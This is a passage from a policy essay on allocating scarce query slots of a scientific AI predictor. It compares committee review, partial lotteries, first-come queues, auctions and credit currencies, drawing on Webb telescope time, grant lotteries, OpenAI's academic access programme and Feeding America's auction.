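Astronomers who want to observe a supernova can't wait eight months for a committee, so observatories let the director award some time outside the annual round. This is called director's discretionary time, and Webb applicants can request it at any time, according to STScI's *JWST Opportunities and Policies*. Astronomers can also win time in advance for an event that may never happen. In the fifth-year round, Webb's committee recommended about 14 hours for observing an asteroid that threatens Earth, if one appears.

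A predictor would need both arrangements. If a new disease broke out, the operator's director could give slots within hours to the laboratories studying it. It would be better for health agencies to apply for emergency slots before an outbreak, so that reviewers had time to consider the plan and safety staff had time to vet the people. Because discretionary slots are an easy way to do favours, the operator should cap them and publish who received them and why.

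Observatories also reserve guaranteed time for the teams that built their instruments. Scientists may spend a decade building an instrument and publish little during that time, so the promise of early observations helps to recruit them. Guaranteed time leaves fewer hours for other applicants. Under Webb's rules, the builders' choice of targets also limits what others can do, because they may not repeat an observation from a guaranteed programme without a scientific reason.

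The builders of a predictor and whoever donated its computing would have a similar claim. But first choice of questions would be worth more to them than first choice of targets is to astronomers, because a famous problem needs solving only once. OpenAI effectively had unlimited guaranteed time for the Navier–Stokes problem. If a predictor's operator reserved 1,000 slots for its builders and 500 for emergencies, 8,500 would remain and the oversubscription ratio for everyone else would rise from 5 to about 5.9. That seems a fair way to reward the builders, provided their share is fixed in advance and shrinks after a few years.

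### When the review costs more than the answer

Peeples tells Hubble's reviewers to expect to spend 30 to 45 minutes on each proposal, including comments. If Webb's reviewers took the same time, five readings of each of 2,855 proposals would take between 7,000 and 11,000 hours, before any panel met. The reviewers were allocating about 8,000 hours of observing. That much reviewing is worthwhile for a telescope, because there is only one Webb and an hour on it is worth far more than an hour of an astronomer's time.

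It may not be worth it for a predictor. The cost of review for each slot awarded is

C = R × n × h × w

where R is the oversubscription ratio, n is the number of reviewers per request, h is the hours each one spends and w is the value of an hour of their time. With a ratio of 5, five reviewers, 0.6 hours each and $100 an hour, C is $1,500. A modest question in the earlier example used about $650 of computing. The operator would be spending more than twice as much on choosing the question as on answering it.

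In total, the review would take 150,000 hours, the work of nearly 90 full-time reviewers, and cost $15 million. The same money would buy about 23,000 more answers at $650 each. The operator could then serve 33,000 of the 50,000 requests without ranking any of them. This works only if the operator can get the chips, and somebody would still have to screen requests for danger. But where money can buy more capacity, an operator should compare the cost of a committee with that of answering more questions. Even a month of expert review would cost little compared with answering a question as expensive as Navier–Stokes.

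Committee review is also slow. Webb's applicants waited five months for a decision. If decisions about access to the predictor took that long, an open model might catch up with it before a researcher heard back.

An operator can also try out a question, which an observatory usually can't do with a target. Running each of the 50,000 requests for 1% of a slot would use 500 slots' worth of computing, or about $325,000. Some questions would prove easy and need no more time, while others would look hopeless or too vague to answer. The operator can't judge from a trial whether an answer would matter to science, but trials could greatly reduce the number of requests reviewers have to read.

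AI is making proposals much easier to write. STScI allows applicants to use it if they disclose this, and disqualifies proposals that cite papers an AI made up. Reviewers may not upload proposals to AI tools, because the contents are confidential. In the fifth-year round, STScI issued five warnings over AI use and disqualified nobody for it. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz tell applicants that the process "is not a lottery", and report that the people who submitted the most proposals had none accepted. That may discourage some applicants, but someone who has an AI write a proposal loses almost nothing if it fails, and reviewers still spend the same three hours on it.

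Limits on submissions are a more reliable defence. The US National Institutes of Health now allows each lead investigator six grant applications a year, according to *Understanding the NIH's policy on AI* (2025). STScI can reject near-identical proposals from the same team. An operator would need to link requests to real people to enforce either rule, which is another reason to check identities.

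An operator should also avoid dividing slots between fields by demand, as Webb divides hours between panels. Suppose geologists and virologists each submit 5,000 requests and get equal shares of the slots. If the virologists then use AI to submit 15,000, their share would rise from half to three-quarters, even if their science had not improved. Fixed shares for each field, which the operator could revise every few years, would remove the incentive to submit more requests to gain a larger share.

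### Awarding budgets to projects

Most of these costs fall if reviewers judge projects instead of single questions. If the 50,000 questions belonged to 2,500 projects of 20 questions each, the operator could award 20 slots to each of the best 500. Reviewing all 2,500 would take about 7,500 hours, the work of four to five full-time reviewers, and cost $75 per slot. Even if a project took twice as long to read as a question, the review would cost much less than the answers.

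Budgets also suit the way people do research. A chemist's second question depends on the answer to her first, so she can't list all 20 in advance. With a budget, she can change direction without applying again, much as crystallographers can use their shifts on whichever crystals turn out well. Splitting a project into ten requests would no longer improve anyone's chances. Safety staff would also benefit, because they could read a project's questions together.

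The drawback is that nobody reviews individual questions for merit, so a team might spend its last eight slots on trivial questions before the slots expire. The operator could award five slots first and release the other 15 after a short progress report. Astronomers already do something similar when they ask for a little telescope time and use the results to support a larger request.

Budgets could also shut out people with only one question, such as an independent mathematician. Webb's operators address this by keeping separate pools for projects of different sizes. In the sixth year, they expect to give about 1,000 of the telescope's 7,700 hours to proposals that need 20 hours or less. A predictor's operator could similarly set aside 1,000 slots for single questions, run a quick trial of each one, and have one or two reviewers read those that pass.

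## Drawing lots among good proposals

A partial lottery is a random draw among proposals that reviewers judged good but could not reliably rank. Reviewers still grade everything. The operator accepts the proposals they clearly like best, rejects the ones they clearly like least, and draws lots for the remaining places. For a predictor with 50,000 requests and 10,000 slots, it could work like this:

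1. Reviewers grade every request, and the operator ranks the requests by average grade.
2. The operator accepts the top 4,000 and rejects the bottom 30,000.
3. That leaves 16,000 requests for 6,000 slots. The operator draws 6,000 of them at random, so each has a 37.5% chance.

Under a strict ranking, the requests in places 4,001 to 10,000 would all win. In the lottery, about 2,250 of those 6,000 win, and the other 3,750 lose their slots to requests that reviewers ranked lower. Because panels often disagree, a second set of reviewers would probably replace about 4,500 of the strict ranking's winners. The lottery therefore changes fewer results than a fresh review would, but its choices would be slightly worse on average, while the second set's would be as good as the first's.

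### How wide the middle band should be

The less accurate the reviewers are, the more requests should go into the draw. Suppose the average grades, out of 100, follow a bell curve centred on 50, with about two-thirds of requests between 40 and 60. The 10,000th-best request then scores about 58. If average grades are typically wrong by 6 points, a request with 55 could easily be better than one with 61. The operator could therefore draw lots among all requests within 6 points of the cut-off, which gives almost the same bands as the example above. Other margins of error give different bands:

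| Typical error in the average grade | Accepted outright | Entered in the draw | Chance in the draw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 points | 6,300 | 8,400 | 44% |
| 6 points | 3,700 | 16,500 | 38% |
| 12 points | 1,000 | 31,000 | 29% |

More reviewers would make the average grade more accurate, but only slowly. If reviewers make independent errors of typical size s, the average of n grades has a typical error of

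e = s / √n

If five reviewers are each off by about 13 points, their average is off by about 6. Halving that error would take 20 reviewers per request and raise the cost of review from $1,500 to $6,000 per slot. Drawing lots makes more sense than paying for that much precision, at least for modest questions.

The operator can measure the error by sending 500 requests to a second set of reviewers and comparing the grades. This would take about 1,500 hours, or 1% of the time spent on the main review.

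The Swiss National Science Foundation, which adopted partial lotteries in 2019, also uses estimated error to decide which proposals enter the draw. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) describes its method. A statistical model estimates each proposal's quality and a plausible range around it, allowing for strict and lenient reviewers. The foundation then finds the proposal that would win the last grant if ranking alone decided. It funds proposals whose whole range lies above that proposal's estimate, rejects those whose whole range lies below it, and enters the rest in the draw.

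The draw can be very small. When Goldberg and his colleagues applied the Swiss method to 353 proposals from 2020, it accepted 28% outright and entered only 3.7%, or about 13 proposals, in the draw. When they assumed more cautiously that a missing grade could have been anything from the lowest to the highest possible, the share in the draw rose to 27%. The operator should publish its assumptions about error before the round begins, because they can matter as much as the grades.

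### Choosing the odds

Goldberg and colleagues propose a different lottery called MERIT. It starts with a range of plausible grades for each request, for example from the lowest grade a reviewer gave it to the highest. If one request's range lies entirely above another's, MERIT treats it as better. If the ranges overlap, either could be better. MERIT then chooses each request's probability of winning, pᵢ, to get the best result in the worst case:

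maximise over p: the minimum over σ of Σ pᵢ · 1[σ(i) ≤ k]

Here k is the number of slots, σ is any ranking that fits the ranges, and the last term equals 1 if request i is truly among the best k. The sum is how many of those k requests the operator can expect to choose.

Suppose two requests with overlapping ranges compete for one slot. If the operator chooses one itself, it may choose the worse one, whereas tossing a coin guarantees a 50% chance of choosing the better one. MERIT also never accepts a request over a clearly better one, which can happen when a funder draws lots among everything above a minimum standard.

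Under both MERIT and the Swiss method, adding capacity can reduce some proposals' chances, because moving the cut-off can bring more proposals into the draw. In the Swiss data, increasing the number of grants from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 75% to 52% under the Swiss method. If an operator finds extra computing halfway through a round, it should hold a second draw among the losers instead of recalculating everyone's odds.

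A more serious problem is that one reviewer can still make a large difference, even though lotteries are supposed to make small differences in grades matter less. In the example with a 6-point margin, a request just below the middle band has no chance, while one just inside it has a 38% chance. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested the Swiss method and their own MERIT on grades from two AI conferences. Under either method, changing one grade by one point could change a paper's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points.

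Their solution is the Clipped Linear Lottery, in which the chance of winning rises steadily with the average grade:

pᵢ = clip(w × uᵢ + b)

Here uᵢ is a request's average grade, and w sets how steeply its chance of a slot rises with that grade. The operator chooses b so that the probabilities add up to the number of slots. Clipping sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so the lottery never picks the weakest requests and always picks the strongest.

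For the predictor, the chance of winning could rise from zero at a grade of 53 to certainty at 65. One extra point from one of five reviewers would raise the average by 0.2 points and the chance by less than 2 percentage points. The graduated lottery would also choose better questions than an equal draw. Ranking would raise the winners' average grade above that of 10,000 requests chosen at random. Under the bell-curve assumptions above, the equal draw would keep about 84% of that gain and the graduated lottery about 94%.

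The graduated lottery seems the better choice for a predictor, although it is harder to explain. The Swiss foundation draws its winners publicly from a glass jar, which anybody can understand. Goldberg and colleagues have not tested whether applicants would find graduated odds more legitimate than equal ones.

### What funders have found

The Health Research Council of New Zealand started the current wave of grant lotteries in 2013. Goldberg and colleagues (2025) say that the council, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy (which funds the humanities and social sciences) give every proposal above a quality threshold an equal chance. Their 2026 paper instead groups these funders with those that accept the best proposals automatically, so the rules may vary between schemes. Without automatic acceptance, if the predictor's operator drew 10,000 winners from the best 20,000 requests,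 about 2,000 of the top 4,000 would lose.

In April 2025, the British Academy extended its trial for small research grants after the diversity of both applicants and award holders increased, according to the title of its announcement, which Goldberg and colleagues cite. This is encouraging, but a change over time could have other causes, such as better publicity or a different mix of subjects.

The draw itself also probably did not remove much bias. If the predictor's reviewers mark newcomers down by 2 points, and newcomers are a small share of applicants, their success rate falls from 20% to about 15% under a strict ranking and to about 16% with an equal draw in the middle band. The lottery barely helps because biased grades still determine who enters the draw. A lottery could do more by persuading people who had assumed they would lose to apply, which would fit the British Academy's report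 of more diverse applicants.

A German funding programme tried drawing lots before peer review, so that reviewers only had to read the proposals that won the draw. Luebber and colleagues (2025) found that this was associated with better representation of women and lower estimated economic costs. If the predictor's operator drew 20,000 of the 50,000 requests and reviewed only those, review would cost $6 million instead of $15 million, but reviewers would never see about 60% of the best questions. Drawing lots before review might therefore suit cheap questions, but it would be a poor way to choose among expensive ones.

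Applicants seem fairly open to lotteries. Goldberg and colleagues report that surveys have found majority support among PhD-level scientists for adding some randomness to the peer review of grants. Their sources include a survey of applicants connected with the New Zealand scheme. But this support might not carry over to a predictor, because a scientist who misses out on a query slot may see a rival publish the answer, whereas one who misses out on a grant can apply again with the same idea.

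Other benefits are mostly hopes. Supporters expect lotteries to encourage riskier research, stop past winners from accumulating money, and discourage applicants from over-polishing their proposals. Funders also expect to save time. The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that studies how research works, argues that panellists can "agree to disagree" about similar proposals and leave the decision to chance. Saving time this way is plausible, but Goldberg and colleagues report it as a reason funders gave for adopting lotteries and don't measure the time saved.

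### OpenAI's lottery and the queue that replaced it

OpenAI used a lottery to allocate access to its models in 2026. In July it announced a programme to give 100,000 researchers free access to its best models (*Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, OpenAI, 2026). It planned to start with 10,000 that summer and expand to the full number through 2027. Applicants had to belong to a selected, degree-granting institution with a high level of research activity. OpenAI also asked them to verify their affiliation and describe their research and how they would use the models.

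Each successful applicant could invite four colleagues from the same institution, and every colleague used up one of the programme's places.

Within two weeks, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications covering up to 65,000 places. On 10 August, it announced that it would fill the first 10,000 places by lottery among eligible applicants. Those who lost would remain eligible for later rounds, and new applicants would join a waitlist.

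The odds depended on how many colleagues the winners brought. If all 13,000 applicants were eligible, each had about a 77% chance if every winner came alone, but about a 15% chance if every winner used all five places, because only 2,000 teams could then win. An operator that allows teams should ask for their exact size before the draw, so that applicants know their odds and large teams don't use up places unexpectedly.

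This was a lottery among eligible people, with no announced ranking of their projects. It was much cheaper to run than a partial lottery, and it suited a general tool that researchers could use for everything from proofs to grant applications. It would be a poor way to allocate a predictor's most expensive slots, because an outstanding question would have no better chance than a trivial one.

By mid-November, 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). OpenAI then doubled its target to 200,000 researchers and, after feedback from researchers, replaced the lottery with first come, first served. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, published on 16 November, offered 50,000 new grants from 23 November. Each grant covered the recipient and up to two collaborators, so the round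 could serve 150,000 people. OpenAI promised to email account activation instructions to qualifying people on the waitlist before applications opened.

The new grants provided the cheaper Plus plan instead of Pro. OpenAI said most participants in the pilot would have stayed within the Plus limits, so it could serve more people by giving each one less. Any operator should check for unused capacity like this before spending money on a better way to choose winners.

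OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* required applicants to be research faculty or postdoctoral researchers at an eligible institution in a supported country, and to have published in the past three years in one of seven areas, including biology, physics and mathematics. Successful applicants got access for up to 12 months, and their collaborators could now come from other academic institutions. Independent mathematicians would have been ineligible in both rounds, so the choice between a lottery and a queue would not have affected them.

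### Who wins a race to apply

First come, first served favours people who are awake when applications open. If an operator in California opened them at 9 a.m. on a Monday in November, it would be 10.30 p.m. in Delhi and 2 a.m. on Tuesday in Tokyo. A researcher who was teaching, in surgery or on a ship would also lose out. In a lottery with a two-week window, everybody who applied in time would have the same chance.

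A queue also favours people who hear about it early. OpenAI announced the November round a week in advance. People who had joined the waitlist got their own instructions, which spared them a race at an inconvenient hour but rewarded them for hearing about the programme sooner. A lottery reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, because people who never hear about the programme can't enter.

Well-organised institutions do better in a queue too. A large university can alert its researchers on the first morning and have staff ready to confirm their affiliations, while a small one may take days to reply to an email. A longer window gives the small university time to catch up. Both rules still favour institutions that are already on the operator's list.

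Still, a queue can be the better choice when there is enough for nearly everyone. OpenAI offered 50,000 grants in November, almost four times the number of applications it had received by 10 August. If fewer than 50,000 eligible people applied, their order would affect only how soon they got access, and a lottery would have made them wait needlessly for a closing date. OpenAI's switch is therefore weak evidence against lotteries when there are five requests for every slot. With that much demand, a queue for 10,000 slots could fill within minutes, with many slots going to people using software to submit their forms. A predictor's operator should use a fixed window and a draw, and switch to a queue only if the round is undersubscribed.

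### Wasted information, lazy reviewers and extra tickets

The best argument against a partial lottery is that it ignores information, since it can give two requests the same chance even when reviewers think one is probably better. Goldberg and colleagues prove that an operator can never gain from drawing lots if it has a complete and correct statistical model of its reviewers and wants only the best expected result. This is because a lottery's expected value is an average of the values of the selections it might produce, and an average can't exceed the best of them.

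Goldberg and colleagues reply that funders rarely have such a model, because reviewers differ in complicated ways and nobody can check their grades against a proposal's true quality. MERIT therefore protects against the worst case. In simulations where the Swiss foundation's model was correct, MERIT also chose about as many of the best proposals as the Swiss method or a strict ranking based on the model.

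The reply works when rankings are uncertain, but it doesn't justify ignoring strong evidence. An operator that trusts its reviewers should limit the draw to closely ranked proposals or give higher-ranked ones better odds. It might also accept a small loss in quality because a lottery lets it truthfully tell a rejected applicant that she was unlucky.

Reviewers may also stop trying if chance decides the difficult cases. A tired reviewer could give every request a middling grade and leave the choice to the lottery. The danger is real because lotteries are supposed to save time by reducing argument about exactly these cases. The operator can reduce it by setting the bands itself after the grades arrive, so that reviewers can't vote to send a request to the draw. The 500 repeat reviews would also show whether grades were becoming less consistent from year to year. If they were, the operator could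 replace careless reviewers before widening the band.

Lotteries also reward people who enter many times. Someone who submitted ten requests in the middle band, each with a 37.5% chance, would have about a 99% chance of winning at least one slot. AI makes the extra nine easy to write. Merit review has the same weakness, but submitting copies of a weak request helps little if reviewers reject them all.

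A team can also improve its odds by having each member submit an application that names the others. In OpenAI's summer lottery, five colleagues could in principle have done this. At a 15% chance per application, at least one would have won about 57% of the time, unless OpenAI linked their applications. The operator should let each person appear in only one entry per round.

The operator should draw projects instead of single questions, so that splitting a project doesn't improve its chances. With 2,500 projects competing for 500 budgets of 20 slots each, the operator could accept the best 200, reject 1,500 and draw 300 from the 800 in the middle band, giving each of those a 37.5% chance. At those odds, about one in ten projects that stayed in the middle band for five draws would lose all five. The operator could guarantee a place to any project that had lost three draws.

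## Selling or auctioning queries

Charging for queries favors someone who would pay $10,000 for an answer over someone who would pay $10, whereas a lottery gives them the same chance. It also raises money that the operator can spend on more computing. But the person who would pay only $10 may have an excellent question and little research funding.

### Posted prices and auctions

The simplest method is a posted price. The operator announces what a query slot costs and serves anyone who pays until the slots run out. A public operator would probably aim for cost recovery, which means charging enough to cover its costs and no more. If each answer uses computing worth c, the operator spends F a year on everything else, and it sells N answers, the price is

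P = c + F / N

With $650 of computing per answer, $3.5 million of other costs and 10,000 answers, the price P is $1,000 per answer. This price does not reflect demand. If people requested 20,000 answers at that price, the operator would need another rule to decide which half of the requests to reject.

An auction finds the price at which demand matches supply. In a uniform-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, the highest bidders win, and every winner pays the highest losing bid. If four researchers bid $100, $80, $60 and $40 for three slots, the top three win and each pays $40.

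If everybody wants just one slot, nobody gains by lying about what an answer is worth to them. The researcher who values an answer at $60 would still pay $40 if she bid $50, and if she bid $30 she would lose a slot worth more to her than its price. The lowest bidder could win by bidding $70, but the price would then rise to $60, more than the answer is worth to that bidder. A laboratory that wants several slots, however, has a reason to bid low, because one of its losing bids could set the price of the slots it wins.

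Now suppose the lowest bidder has the most valuable question and bid $40 because that was all she had:

| Bid | Scientific value of the question | Result |
|---:|---:|---|
| $100 | 30 | Wins |
| $80 | 50 | Wins |
| $60 | 40 | Wins |
| $40 | 90 | Loses |

The auction selects questions worth 120 in total, while the best three are worth 180. Choosing three of the four bidders at random would give 157.5 on average, so the auction does worse than chance here. But if the highest bidder had the question worth 90 and the lowest bidder had the one worth 30, the auction would yield 180 and a random draw would still average 157.5. Whether to auction slots therefore depends on how closely bids follow scientific value.

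### When equal rations beat prices

Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, compared selling a scarce good with giving everyone an equal ration. He assumed that a person's demand at price p is

x = A − Bλp + ε

Here A and B are constants, ε is how much more or less the person needs than average, and λ is how much an extra dollar matters to them. λ averages 1 and is higher for poorer people, so they cut back more when the price rises. In Weitzman's ideal allocation, everyone gets the average amount plus their ε, which is what they would buy if all incomes were equal.

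An equal ration ignores need, so it misses this ideal by ε. A market responds to need but also to wealth. At the price p̂ that matches demand to supply, it misses by Bp̂(λ − 1). Weitzman judged each method by the average square of its errors, so prices do better when

V[ε] > B² p̂² V[λ]

where V is the variance, a measure of how widely something varies. In words, prices work better if differences in need affect people's purchases more than differences in wealth do.

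Suppose differences in need typically shift a laboratory's purchases by 3 slots, and differences in wealth shift them by 4. Equal rations then work better than prices, because 3² is less than 4². If grants to poorer laboratories cut the effect of wealth to 2 slots, prices would work better. An operator that already sold slots could use its records to check which method is better. Prices are better if the variance in purchases among laboratories with the same budget is more than half the variance among all laboratories.

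Weitzman assumed that supply is fixed, that need and wealth are unrelated, and that the seller can't tell who needs the good most. He also left out what happens to the money, though he warned that this might be the most important consideration. The predictor poses a further problem, because an equal ration would be a fifth of a slot.

### What a bid reveals

Condorelli (2013), in *Market and non-market mechanisms for the optimal allocation of scarce resources*, dealt with goods that nobody can split. The operator has k identical slots and more than k applicants, who each want one and can't resell it. It wants to maximise some value v, which could be scientific value. It can't observe v directly, but it can see some facts about each applicant, and it can use payments to find out what each is willing to pay, w. The best rule depends on

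E[v | w]

which is the expected value of a question, given what its author would pay. If this rises with w, an auction is best, even if the operator has no interest in money. If it falls, the operator would like to favour low bidders, but then everybody would bid low. It should ignore bids and choose by what it can observe, drawing lots among applicants who look the same.

Some cases fall in between. Higher bids might signal better questions up to $2,000, but mostly signal wealth beyond that. Condorelli proposes capping bids and drawing lots among those who bid the maximum. If expected value instead falls and then rises as bids increase, the operator should set a minimum bid and raffle any unsold slots for free among people who didn't meet it.

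A predictor's operator would already have reviewers' grades, so it should ask whether a higher bid signals a better question among requests with the same grade. Among drug companies it probably does, because a company that expects more from an answer will pay more for it. Between a rich university and a poor one, the higher bid may mostly reflect who has more money. The operator could group bidders with similar budgets and hold a separate auction for each group.

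Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023), in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, added fairness and revenue. Their seller values a dollar of revenue at α and a dollar in an applicant's pocket at ω (they write it as λ), which is higher for people the seller most wants to help. Giving slots free to a whole group, by lottery, can be best only if

α · r_max ≤ E[ω · r]

where r is what a member of the group would pay and r_max is the most that anyone in it would pay. The left side is the value of selling one slot to the keenest buyer. The right side is the value of giving it to a random member. Meeting the condition is enough to justify free slots under a further technical assumption, which the following example satisfies.

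Suppose academics are willing to pay amounts spread evenly from $200 to $1,000, averaging $600. If the operator sets α at 1 and ω at 2 for all of them, the left side is $1,000 and the right side is $1,200, so it should give the slots away. If it can spend revenue on new computing that it values at $1.50 per dollar, α becomes 1.5, the left side rises to $1,500, and giving free slots to all academics is no longer best.

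When the buyers are companies, Akbarpour and colleagues expect revenue to be worth far more than the buyers' gains, which favours market prices. They also find that when one group gets goods free and another buys them, the free goods should usually be of middling quality, so it would be a mistake for an operator to give academics only its weakest answers.

One of their results weakens the case for free access. If the operator could give the group cash, free slots for all of its members would never be best. Research funders can do something close to this by giving grants, though a predictor's operator may not have the authority to. However, *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution* (2024) shows that a free option can be justified in more cases when people can also buy from a private market and those most in need are willing to pay least. Researchers are in roughly that position, since they can already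 buy access to general AI models.

Akbarpour and colleagues count only revenue and the benefit to whoever receives the good, but a published answer about malaria may help millions of people who never bid for it. Condorelli's v can include the benefit to those people, so his model fits the predictor better when the aim is scientific value.

### Markets without money

An operator can learn from bids without favouring the rich if it gives everyone a special currency. In 1968, the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described such an auction for time on a computer at Harvard. Users bid for future hours in "yen", which were worthless elsewhere. More important projects had larger budgets, and users got their yen back after their booked hours. Sutherland said this avoided the swings in use that often came with monthly allowances.

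Food banks provide better evidence. The American charity Feeding America distributes donated food among about 200 of them. Until 2005 it offered each truckload to the food bank at the front of a queue, which had a few hours to accept. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) reports that the Idaho food bank was once offered potatoes when its warehouse was full of them. Prendergast, an economist, helped to design the system that replaced the queue. One food-bank director on the design committee told him that socialism was their reason for running a food bank.

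Feeding America feared that an auction for real money would favour food banks in rich areas, so it created a currency called shares. Each food bank's budget depends mainly on how many poor people live in its area. Food banks submit sealed bids twice every weekday, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. The designers considered charging the second-highest bid, which encourages honest bids, but chose the rule that was easier to understand. Every night, Feeding America returns the spent shares to all the food banks in proportion to need.

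To protect small food banks, the rules let them borrow shares without interest, bid jointly for a truckload, or ask Feeding America's staff to bid for them. Any food bank can also bid a negative amount, down to −2,000 shares, and so earn shares by taking food nobody else wants.

Within half a year, 97% of food banks had won at least one load, according to The Week's *What happens when America's Soviet-style food banks embrace free-market economics?* The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reports that the food supply rose by more than 50 million pounds in the first year. Food banks auctioning their own surplus added about 12 million pounds a year. The auction was still running in December 2025, when a Missouri food bank won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares, according to KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025).

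The total supply could have grown for other reasons. Altmann's *Choice by Design* better isolates the auction's effect. He used bids from 2014 to 2017 to estimate what each food bank needed, then simulated the old queue. The auction's benefit was equivalent to a 32.7% increase in the quantity of food. About 88% of food banks were better off, and none was worse off by a statistically significant amount. These results depend on his model of how food banks would have behaved in the queue, but moderate errors wouldn't erase a gain this large.

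Altmann attributes 36% of the improvement to letting food banks show how much they wanted each load, and 48% to offering many loads at once instead of one at a time. A predictor's operator could make the second change without an auction, by collecting requests for a few weeks and then comparing them.

Copying the auction itself would be harder. Food banks bid on different goods, such as truckloads of potatoes or cereal, so they have a reason to save shares for what they need. If every query slot were identical and researchers could use their credits in only one auction, everybody would bid everything they had, and the operator would learn nothing from the bids. To avoid this, the operator would have to let researchers choose when to ask and how much computing to use.

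Suppose 2,500 laboratories each get 100 credits a year to spend on 10,000 slots. If they spend every credit, the average price of a slot is 25 credits. A laboratory that can wait for a quiet month might pay 15 credits a slot and get six, while one racing a rival might pay 40 and get two. The operator would learn which questions were urgent, and rich laboratories would have no advantage unless they could buy other laboratories' credits. Weitzman points out that trading ration tickets makes both sides better off but need not send the goods to those who need them most.

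Someone still has to set the budgets. Feeding America can count poor people, but a predictor's operator has no such simple measure of scientific need. Equal budgets would be easy to defend, but they would give a weak project as much as a strong one. Reviewers could instead set each project's budget once a year and let the researchers decide when to spend it.

### What companies pay for beam time

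Synchrotrons funded by the US Department of Energy give free beam time to researchers who win it on merit and intend to publish. They charge the full cost to companies that want to keep their results secret. The European Synchrotron in Grenoble also sells time to companies that don't want to publish.

This is fair because academics share their results in return, and everyone else can use them. The facility also doesn't have to judge whether a company's project is good science. A predictor's operator could charge in the same way, asking companies for at least $1,000 for a secret answer. Since a useful answer could be worth far more to a drug company, the operator might auction some slots to companies, with $1,000 as the minimum bid.

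### How AI companies charge now

AI companies mostly use posted prices. Subscribers pay a fixed fee for a limited amount of use, while other customers pay for each token. The journalist O'Malley (2026), in *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, says that his $20-a-month ChatGPT plan sometimes shuts him out for hours or days. The $100 plan would give him five times as much use, but he can't comfortably afford it. Subscribers also have little reason to be careful until they approach the limit, because an extra question costs them nothing.

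Meta plans to offer free versions of its AI and auction computing to people who want more. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promises the lowest possible price and says capacity will go to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". A reply with the same title on Jeremy Daly's website objects that auctions don't allocate capacity this way. The objection is right whenever bidders have very different budgets, as in the example with four researchers.

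Those differences could become large in science. At the public price of $50 per million tokens, a laboratory with a $5,000 budget could afford seven questions of 13 million tokens each. Answering the Navier–Stokes question would cost 1,300 times that budget. The Google DeepMind paper *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites the Navier–Stokes proof as evidence that computing can be a bottleneck even in theoretical fields. Free academic seats help with everyday work but don't cover the use of 10,000 agents.

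Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a market for scientific data would ideally price each query by how much uncertainty it removes. The idea seems to suit a predictor, which reports probabilities. If a chemist thought a compound had a 50% chance of working and the predictor raised that to 99%, it would have removed about 92% of her uncertainty, by the standard measure from information theory. But she could avoid paying by claiming she was already nearly sure. A trivial fact would also have the same price as a cure if it removed the same amount of uncertainty. Tomašev and colleagues concede that the value of a query is very hard to judge in advance, and computing cost is a much more practical basis for a price.

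### Combining prices with other rules

Selling slots is fast. A vetted customer could buy an answer in minutes, whereas applicants for time on the Webb telescope wait five months for a committee's decision. Econlib's *Who gains under non-price rationing?* argues that American states slowed Covid vaccination, and caused deaths, by debating how to distribute doses fairly. That is a good reason to keep rules simple, though a lottery can be quick too. An operator could offer 500 slots a year for immediate purchase and allocate the rest on merit. It would have to vet buyers beforehand, because dangerous customers can pay too.

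Prices also discourage people from exaggerating. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets*, a paper on shared computers, notes that users who can set their own priority have a strong incentive to ask for the highest. Free slots create a similar problem, especially now that AI can write the requests. A refundable deposit would help without charging honest applicants. If the operator kept a $20 deposit only when reviewers judged a request frivolous, someone who sent 100 careless requests would risk $2,000. Laboratories that couldn't spare the cash could pay the deposit in credits.

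The strongest argument for selling queries is that the revenue can pay for more answers. Suppose the operator sells 2,000 slots to companies for $5,000 each and gives the other 8,000 to academics. The sales bring in $10 million, which covers the predictor's whole cost at $1,000 for each of the 10,000 slots. If a government already paid for the academic slots, the operator would have $8 million left over, enough to buy computing for about 12,000 more answers.

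Interfluidity's *Price rationing* (2023) argues that prices work best when competing suppliers can expand quickly, and that otherwise a surge in demand mostly raises prices and makes inequality more harmful. Chip supply grows slowly, so for the first few years high prices might do more to exclude poorer researchers than to increase capacity. An operator that profits from scarcity also has less reason to end it, so it should fix the number of slots for sale in advance and commit to spending any surplus on new computing capacity or free slots.

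Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, worries that opportunity will go to whoever has the largest AI budget. He proposes that the US government give every American a monthly token allowance to spend with any certified provider. A levy on the largest AI companies could pay for it. The proposal is for the general public, but research funders could give similar vouchers to scientists who can't pay.

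A voucher could win a slot for the most valuable question in the earlier auction. If reviewers recognised the question's worth and gave its author $45, she could bid $85. She would displace the $60 bidder, and the total scientific value would rise from 120 to 170. The price would also rise from $40 to $60, because there would still be only three slots. If every researcher received $45, all four bids would rise by that amount, the original three winners would win again, and most of the subsidy would go to the operator. While capacity is fixed, funders should give vouchers only to researchers with strong questions and little money.

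## How national programmes ration AI capacity

Some governments give scientists computing directly instead of vouchers to buy it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) does this through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The NSF launched a NAIRR pilot on 24 January 2024 in response to an executive order from President Biden (Taylor 2024, *NSF Launches AI Research Infrastructure Pilot*). The pilot mostly grants time on computers, where researchers run their own software, but some grants are credits for companies' finished models. These credits make the pilot a fairly close test of how a government might share out a scientific predictor.

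### From proposal to computer

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) describes four ways to apply. A researcher who wants to try something small can request a Start-Up project, which provides access to one system for up to three months. She fills in an online form and gets a decision within two weeks. A full research project lasts up to a year and requires a three-page proposal. Teachers have their own route, and the fourth, Deep Partnerships, lets companies work closely with selected projects on terms that vary by company.

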